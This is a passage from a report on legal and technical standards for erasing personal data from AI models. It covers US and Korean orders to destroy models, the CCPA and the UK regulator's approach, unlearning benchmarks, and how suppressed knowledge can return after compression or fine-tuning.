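The hospital has duties of its own if its model contains personal data. The EDPB expects an organisation that uses somebody else's model to check that the developer didn't create it unlawfully. The organisation should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and check more thoroughly where the risks to people are greater. Output filters that the hospital can't remove may count in its favour. A finding against the developer can therefore create legal problems for everyone who built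 on its model, unless the model is anonymous.

The duty to notify others of an erasure depends on the same uncertain judgement about whether the model is anonymous. Article 19 covers only recipients of personal data, so a developer that believes its model is anonymous will notify nobody. If the developer is wrong, models derived from its model will keep the data.

Under Article 19, Ana has the right to ask the developer which companies received her data, and she can then write to each one herself. But the developer of a public model can't name everyone who downloaded it, and any company she reaches may reply that it cannot identify her in its model.

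## Deletion rules and orders to destroy models outside the EU

Regulators outside the EU have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models trained on data the companies had no right to use, which avoids the question of what erasure from a model means. US lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making a wrongdoer give up its profits. European regulators have a similar power, but the clearest examples come from the United States and South Korea.

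### The US orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used its customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology for other businesses.

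The order, quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, required Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information. It also covered face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who expressly consented, but the clause on models had no such exception. The company could train a new model on photographs it had permission to use. It had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement and accept reporting duties for twenty years.

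Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement reproduced in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. He called this a correction to earlier settlements that had let companies keep such technology. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard legal publication, identifies those settlements as Google's, in which it paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook's, in which it paid $5 billion over privacy controls. Neither company had to give up its algorithms.

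The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The companies had collected data from children as young as eight without properly notifying their parents. They paid $1.5 million in 2022. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* that they also had to delete the data and "destroy any algorithms derived from it".

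The FTC let the companies keep a child's data if a parent later consented, but it made no such exception for the models. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the order covered any model developed even partly with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. The companies had 90 days to destroy these models and confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), they also had to explain in a further statement how they had notified parents and how many accounts they had contacted. These terms did not stop them from training a new model on data collected with consent.

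Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement went further than the earlier cases. The FTC required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid also had to stop using facial recognition for five years, as Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* explains, so it could not have used a replacement trained on lawful images during that time. As in the earlier cases, the company had to swear that it had deleted everything.

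The FTC has since used the remedy in varying forms. Its 2024 settlement with X-Mode, which sold data about people's locations, required the company to destroy the data and the products made from them unless it obtained consent or sufficiently anonymized the data. Everalbum had no such option for its models.

All of these companies settled, so no court decided in these cases whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that fought it.

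### The Alipay order

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission issued its order without a settlement. PIPC (2025) concerns a model that Alipay built to predict whether a customer would have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, sent Alipay information on about 16 million users, three times, to help build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in all, and Alipay used this data to calculate scores and update the model.

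None of the users had consented. Many did not need a score either, because Kakao Pay included Android users. iPhone users made up less than 20% of the users who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method.

The commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million). It didn't fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model, a step it regarded as addressing the root of the violations. The announcement doesn't mention whether Alipay may build another model with users' consent, or how it must prove it has destroyed the old one.

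IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts the Alipay order with a 2021 case against Scatter Lab, a chatbot developer, which established that Korean privacy law covers training data. The Alipay order went further by requiring the model to be destroyed. Edaily reported that Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026. Kakao Pay had argued that it merely passed information to a partner, but the court agreed with the commission that Alipay was working for Apple, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Kakao Pay was reportedly considering an appeal. The case was about sending the data abroad, so the court did not decide whether destroying the model was justified.

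### How destruction compares with retraining

Suppose a company trains a facial-recognition model on a million photographs and had no right to use 300,000 of them, including Ana's. If she alone asks for erasure, the retraining standard requires a model trained on the other 999,999. If a regulator orders the company to destroy the model, the influence of all million photographs disappears, including the 700,000 the company could lawfully use.

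The company may then train a new model on those 700,000 photographs. If it follows the same procedure as before, the new model exactly meets the retraining standard for a forget set of 300,000 photographs. But the company has no model until then, and it can't offer the regulator an approximately unlearned version of the old one. The new model also lacks any skills that came only from the unlawful photographs.

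An order to destroy a model is easier to check than an order to alter one, because nobody has to compare the altered model with retrained ones. The regulator only has to establish that the old model is gone and that any new one used permitted data, though neither is easy. Nobody can prove that a company has no hidden copy of a file, so the US orders rely on sworn statements and the risk of prosecution for lying.

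Models derived from the old one are harder to trace. The phrase "in whole or in part" seems broad enough to have covered a second model trained on the first one's answers, if the company had made one, but the regulator would have had to know about the connection.

The main difference is who starts the process and why. Ana can't demand that a model be destroyed. She can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act. When it does, it is usually because a company deceived many people or broke a law protecting them. If a volunteer properly consented to a medical study and later leaves it, destroying the study's model would punish researchers who did nothing wrong.

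### Whether the remedy is too harsh

The orders above concerned fairly specialised models. A large language model is trained on text by an enormous number of people, so an order covering any model developed "in part" with unlawful data could require its destruction because of a single child's post. Removing that post would usually change the model very little. On the earlier estimate, repeating a very large training run would cost about $56 million in computing, or 37 times what WW and Kurbo paid. People who rely on the model would also lose it, even if they had nothing to do with the violation.

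The law firm Skadden (2021) asked early on whether a company should have to delete only the data and be allowed to keep models that do not contain them. Under the EU's test for anonymous models, a company could often keep such models.

The reply rests on Chopra's argument from unlawful gain. A company that pays a fine and keeps the model has in effect bought the data, possibly at a good price. Deleting the dataset doesn't change this, because the company already has what it wanted from the data. The threat of losing a model also gives companies a reason to check their data before training, when leaving out a document is easy. A developer worried about a disproportionate order could keep better records, or train on doubtful data separately so it would lose only part of its system.

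This argument is convincing for Alipay, whose model was built on data that nobody had agreed to share. It is much weaker when the unlawful data make up, say, one ten-thousandth of the training set. The company's gain is then roughly the difference between its model and one retrained without those data. That difference may be tiny, though measuring it properly requires a retrained model. Destroying the whole model takes away far more than the gain, so a regulator would have to justify it as a deterrent.

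A regulator could instead give the company a deadline to replace the model with one trained on lawful data. Developers often replace their large models anyway, so this might cost them little. The unlawful model would stay in use for some months, which seems tolerable if it doesn't reveal anyone's data and much less so if it does.

### California's answer to individual requests

The most explicit American law on individual deletion requests is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people require a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. The law makes exceptions for security, free speech, legal duties and some internal uses that customers would expect.

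The right is narrower than its European counterpart. It would cover Ana's conversations with a chatbot, but probably not her friend's post, because the company didn't collect that from Ana. It may not cover her public blog either, since the law excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The right is therefore weakest for text gathered from the open web, the most common source of data for large language models.

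A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, took effect in January 2025 and states that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This rules out the Hamburg regulator's argument that language models contain no personal data, at least for systems that can output it. If a chatbot has learned Ana's phone number from her conversations and can give it out, the company can't treat her deletion request as applying only to its datasets.

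The amendment doesn't explain how to delete the number from the model. California's general regulations let a business comply with a deletion request by permanently erasing the information, de-identifying it, or combining it with other people's so that it can no longer be linked to anyone. De-identification might, like anonymisation under the GDPR, avoid the need to retrain a model. A company might also argue that a filter is enough, because the amendment refers to "systems" and a chatbot with a reliable filter can't output the number. That reading is possible but doesn't fit well with a duty to erase permanently.

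California privacy agency rules that took effect in January 2026 require risk assessments for some kinds of AI training, but they don't specify how to delete a person's data from a trained model. No California regulator or court seems to have settled that question.

### What the UK regulator obtained

Britain kept the GDPR's right to erasure when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has consulted on how the right applies to generative AI. In responses collected in the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mainly argued that retraining a model to remove someone's influence would be impractical or technically impossible. They wanted to handle erasure with output filters.

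According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*, the ICO did not accept that filters amount to erasure, pointing out that a filter does not delete data from the model. In *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, the campaign group Privacy International calls filters inherently unreliable because they can't cover every case, and argues that companies should not distribute their models until people can exercise their rights properly. That argument is one reply to the complaint that erasure costs too much, since a company could have solved the problem before release. Applied to models already in use, it would come close to an order to destroy them.

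On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced changes by ten developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a supervision programme that began with eleven companies. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

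The ten companies had introduced or promised clearer information about how they use people's data, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* all concern how companies explain their use of data. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple agreed to document its purposes and the filters it applies to training data.

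"Stronger ways to exercise rights" could include erasure, but none of the reported commitments is a promise to remove anyone from a trained model. Drawing on a press report, Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, lists such removal among the problems the ICO accepts are still open. The ICO's published expectations cover people's rights and whether models contain personal data, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) summarises these expectations as four demands: a lawful basis, meaningful transparency, a way for people to exercise their rights, and safeguards that materially reduce risk. None of the four requires a company to match a retrained model.

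The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and it is raising this with the government. It expects privacy techniques to improve. For now, British companies know that the regulator doesn't count a filter as deletion, but they don't know what it would accept instead.

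## Standards that judge what the model reveals

An outcome-based standard judges erasure by what a model or the service around it reveals, whatever its training history. For example, someone who mainly wants a chatbot to stop giving out her phone number can check by asking for it, and may not care whether the company retrained the model. Researchers and regulators use four main versions of this standard.

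| Standard | What the tester measures | Pass mark | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verbatim extraction | How much of a passage the model reproduces after seeing its opening words | Little or no overlap with the original | Anyone who has the passage and can query the model |
| No answers about the person | How many questions about the person the model answers correctly | None, or no more than a model that never trained on their data | Anyone who knows the right answers |
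| No successful membership inference | Whether the model's errors on the person's records differ from its errors on records it never trained on | Guesses no better than chance | The developer, or anyone who can see the model's probabilities |
| Filtered outputs | Whether the whole service, including its filters, gives out the person's data | No leaks, even when testers try to get round the filter | The company that runs the service, or a regulator |

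No law sets a number for any of these pass marks. CNIL, for example, wants filters that nobody can circumvent but doesn't say how many attempts a filter must withstand.

The usual measure of overlap is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It suits extraction tests, but researchers also use it to grade answers to questions, where it can mislead. If the right answer is "Ana lives in Lisbon", the wrong answer "Ana lives in Porto" scores 75 because it shares three of the four words, while the correct answer "Lisbon" scores 40 or less, depending on the version.

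### How four benchmarks score forgetting

Researchers usually apply these standards through benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with scoring rules. Yoon and colleagues reviewed four leading benchmarks and found that only two use a retrained model.

| Benchmark | What the model must forget | How it scores forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | How strongly the model prefers right answers to wrong ones | Yes |
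| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Overlap with the text, overlap with right answers, and membership inference | Only in the membership score; for overlap, lower is better |
| RWKU | Famous people | Several kinds of question, and membership inference | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote 20 questions and answers for each of 200 invented authors, trained models on all of them, and tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a removed author, they calculated a truth ratio:

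truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25. The right answer is reworded because training may have raised the probability of one particular wording. An erasure method passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its model's ratios and those of a model trained only on the remaining authors.

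None of the four methods tested passed when removing data about two authors. With only 40 questions, the test would usually miss a gap of less than about 30 percentage points between the two distributions, so the methods were failing badly. Some passed with larger forget sets, but only by making the models unusable. One method left a model that answered a question about an author's career with a few words and then "running running running". *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. But several later papers use its questions without the retrained model and count unlearning as successful when the model no longer gives the right answer.

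For a benchmark with real text, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, trained models with seven billion parameters on BBC articles or the Harry Potter books, then tested eight unlearning methods. Their membership score is:

membership score = (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained model) ÷ A for the retrained model

Here A is the chance that the model predicts a removed article worse than an article it never trained on. For the retrained model it was 0.47, close to an even chance. A score within 5% of zero passes. A large negative score means that the model still predicts the removed articles too well, and a large positive one means that it predicts them suspiciously badly. These are some of the results for the news articles:

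| Model | Overlap with removed text | Overlap with right answers about it | Membership score | Overlap with right answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO plus training on retained articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

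Gradient ascent has perfect scores for forgetting and nearly passes the membership test, but only because it left the model unable to answer questions about anything. The next method's overlap with the removed text and with the right answers is below the retrained model's, but its membership score of 108.1% means that A was about 0.98. The model did so badly on the removed articles that a tester could almost always tell them apart from articles the model had never seen.

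*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where a company is told to make its model forget a person, such as Stephen King, but nobody can list the documents that mention him. The model writes its own texts about him, and the company uses these as a substitute forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about 200 famous people, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model could originally answer all the questions. Of these, 6,984 are designed to trick the model into answering.

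In RWKU's tests, models that seemed to have forgotten a person revealed more when given trick questions or fill-in-the-blank sentences. RWKU does not compare these models with one retrained without the person's data, and its membership test sets no limit on how badly a model should do on texts about the person. The test could therefore reward a model for doing so badly on those texts that MUSE would count the result as a privacy leak.

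In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aim instead to stop models from helping people make weapons or attack computer systems. A method succeeds if it lowers a model's accuracy on 4,157 four-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25%, while its general knowledge scores stay about the same. Comparing the result with a retrained model would make little sense, because nobody has asked for particular documents to be removed. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the unrestricted model for approved users such as security professionals, an arrangement that someone who asked for their data to be erased would be unlikely to accept.

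### When zero is the wrong score

Suppose a tester asks three versions of a chatbot 100 questions about Ana. The original answers 90 correctly. A version retrained without her data answers 12 correctly, because it can guess from her name and town that she speaks Portuguese and went to a certain school. A third version, trained to withhold anything about her, answers none. The tester's rule determines whether the last two pass.

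| Rule | Retrained model (12%) | Suppressed model (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers | Fails | Passes |
| No more correct answers than a retrained model | Passes | Passes |
| About as many correct answers as a retrained model | Passes | Fails |

Under the top rule, a model that has never seen Ana's data fails. Before Maini and colleagues trained a Llama model on their invented authors, its answers already scored 36 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Some of that overlap is shared wording, but it shows that a model can score above zero without having trained on the data.

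The middle rule stops a company from leaving extra knowledge of Ana in the model, but it accepts the suppressed model, which doesn't behave like the retrained one. If the questions are independent, a retrained model would get all 100 wrong about three times in a million, while the suppressed model always does. The ε in the definition of approximate unlearning would have to be at least 12.8 to allow for that difference, whereas Koloskova and colleagues used 1.

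Suppressing what the model reveals about Ana can also harm her. An outsider could ask about several people like her, find that the chatbot usually gets about 12% of answers right, and notice that it gets none right about her. With 20 questions this would be weak evidence, since a retrained model would also score zero about 8% of the time, but with 100 it would be close to proof. If the chatbot refused to discuss her, as in the earlier village example, the outsider would notice even sooner. The outsider can infer that she probably asked for deletion, and therefore that the company once had her data. If the company is a dementia clinic, that could harm her more than a correct guess about her school.

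A sensible tester would use different rules for facts a model could guess and facts it couldn't. A retrained model has almost no chance of guessing Ana's phone number, so requiring zero correct answers there agrees with the retraining standard. For facts that can be guessed, the tester needs to know how often a model gets them right without her data. Retraining would show this, but asking the model about similar people who were never in its training data might be good enough and takes almost no computation.

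Counting correct answers also misses harmful false ones. If the chatbot invents a criminal conviction for Ana, a benchmark that checks only for true answers counts the erasure as successful.

### The case for judging outputs

Outcome-based standards directly address many people's fear that somebody will learn something about them. Yoon and colleagues, who defend the retraining standard, accept that preventing disclosure is often enough when the only aim is to control what a model reveals. Bogen and colleagues go further and suggest that output suppression is often what the people involved really care about.

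These standards can also catch disclosures that retraining would not prevent, such as an address the model learned from a friend's post or the inference about the miner's lung disease. A company could tell its chatbot not to guess at the health of named individuals without removing what the model has learned about mining and disease.

CNIL points out that a chatbot service may also add information from a web search or a database to the model's answer, so people can wrongly conclude that the model contains their data. In that case, retraining the model would not stop the leak. Testing the whole service would reveal the leak whatever its source, but the company would still have to find that source to fix it.

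The biggest practical advantage of judging what the model reveals is that people can test the chatbot they are worried about. A regulator could ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon and repeat them after every update, without seeing the training data or trusting a training log. Ana could run a smaller test herself. The comparisons with many retrained models described earlier would take years of computing for the largest models. Suppression is also quick, since a company could add a filter the day Ana's request arrives.

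### What the questions miss

A test that finds no leaks provides hardly any information about kinds of question the tester didn't ask, as RWKU's results with trick questions and fill-in-the-blank questions suggest. Even for the kinds the tester did ask, 100 questions without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if 10,000 people asked for Ana's number in similar ways, 300 of them might get it.

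A model can also stop giving an answer without losing it. Suppose it originally gave Ana's home town a probability of 60%, and after suppression it gives the right town 45% and a wrong one 50%. If the tester always takes the model's most likely answer, the model seems to have forgotten. But many chatbots choose their answers partly at random, so users would get the right town almost half the time. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting, which is partly why they use probabilities as well as answers.

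Filters have similar limits. They often use a classifier to decide what to block, and classifiers make mistakes. A strict filter may block any mention of people who share Ana's name, while a loose one may miss her number when it appears in an unexpected form.

Repeatedly altering a model to suppress data can degrade it. Lee and colleagues removed four batches of news articles one after another, as a company would if it kept receiving requests, and the models tended to get much worse at answering questions about the articles they were supposed to keep. Larger removals also did more damage. Filters avoid this problem because they don't change the model.

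Better test questions would not satisfy someone who objects that the company used their data without permission. A test for leaks does not check for skills the model gained from the data, so the hospital could keep using its unlawfully trained diagnostic model.

### When suppressed knowledge comes back

Suppressed information can return even when nobody is trying to get it back. Companies often compress models by storing each parameter with fewer digits, so that the models run faster or fit on smaller computers. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that this can reverse unlearning because rounding can erase small changes to the parameters, and most unlearning methods make only small changes to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

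Suppose a compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. On average, a change of 0.01 would survive the rounding in only one parameter in ten. This is roughly what happens in 4-bit storage, which allows 16 values. 8-bit storage allows 256, so the steps are about 16 times finer and a change of 0.01 would always survive. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) accordingly found that 8-bit versions generally behaved much more like the uncompressed models than 4-bit ones did.

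*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that compressing a model restored forgotten knowledge for every gradient-based method it tested, with recovery gaps of 0.06 to 0.07. Some other methods seemed to withstand compression, but only because they had hardly changed the model. Across 94 experiments, they had reduced accuracy on the material to be forgotten by an average of 1.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

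Newer methods do better, so compression may turn out to be a solvable problem:

- *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of knowledge in 8-bit or 4-bit versions, at the price of some general ability in the 4-bit ones.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that memorisation of the removed news articles and books stayed low after 4-bit compression.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) changes only about 0.1% of the parameters. It improved the gap between what the model knew about retained and forgotten news by up to 8% over an earlier method designed for compression.

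Each of these tests checks for a weakness that the researchers already knew about. A model that passes a compression test may still fail in other ways, and further training is harder to guard against. Businesses routinely fine-tune general models on their own documents. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that this can bring back forgotten content even when the new documents are harmless and don't include it. Ideally, a model retrained without the deleted data would not recover the content, since it never learned it from that data.

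A model that easily passes the usual tests may even be more likely to regain the erased information. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) trained models further after unlearning. On three models with between three and eight billion parameters, the methods that had looked best before this training let the most information return. Some of the methods that let almost none return had wrecked the model. Choosing a method by its test score could therefore mean choosing the one that hides information best.

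These results matter most when a company publishes a model's parameters. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a model can't enforce a filter, so each developer who uses it would have to add one. Suppression built into the parameters is included in the download, but anyone can then compress the model or train it further. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on medical notes could accidentally bring back Ana's phone number, and would have no reason to check for it.

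### Combining the standards

Several proposals try to keep the practical advantages of outcome tests while limiting the influence of the data. One is to train the model with differential privacy from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues did this for VaultGemma and found no exact or near-exact copying of its training data in their tests. The mathematical guarantee also holds if someone later changes the parameters. Compressing the model or training it on other documents can't bring back much from a single record, because the model never learned much from it.

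This seems to be the best available protection for a model whose parameters will be public. But the developer must choose it before training and accept a less useful model. It would also protect Ana's phone number less if she put it at the bottom of every message than if she posted it once.

Developers can also test against a retrained model at a smaller scale. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune a general model on the texts in question, so they can get a retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, which is the last stage and takes the least compute. A hospital that fine-tuned its own model could easily do the same, although it might as well use the retrained model.

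For a very large model, the developer would test a method on small models and assume that it works as well on the large one. This is risky because a result on one model may not hold on another. In the TRIAGE experiments, further training did not repair three versions of one Llama model that unlearning had wrecked, but the same kind of training partly repaired the damage when the starting model was more fragile.

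A small retrained model is particularly useful for checking whether knowledge is only hidden. Suppose a suppressed model answers 0% of the questions about Ana and a retrained model answers 12%. The developer then gives both the same small amount of further training. If the suppressed model jumps to 50% and the retrained one reaches only 14%, the suppressed model must still have contained something about her. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses this approach for models that handle images and text. It requires the same amount of training for both models, because almost any model can learn the facts if it sees them often enough. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that store facts as links between entities, using further training that contains none of the forgotten facts.

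Bogen and colleagues propose a standard for judges and regulators that depends less on measurement. They doubt that technical methods will improve much soon, and suggest asking whether a company has made reasonable best efforts, which could mean removing specific data from the model and suppressing related information in its answers. A company that had done this would not face a massive fine if the model still produced something similar. A regulator judging the suppression could consider how hard it is for skilled testers to extract the information.

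In Ana's case, reasonable efforts might mean searching the training data for every document about her, immediately filtering her details out of answers, and leaving the documents out of the next training run. The company could also be expected to test the model with differently worded questions, and to repeat the tests on any compressed version it offers. No single step would satisfy the retraining standard, but together they would address both the use of her data and the risk of disclosure.

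The weakness is the word "reasonable", which a company with an expensive model will be tempted to interpret in its own favor. A regulator would need to decide in advance which tests a company must run and how long the old model may stay in use. A few months might be acceptable for a chatbot behind a well-tested filter. The same delay would be much harder to justify for a model that anyone can download, since copies containing Ana's data would remain in use after the company replaced its own.
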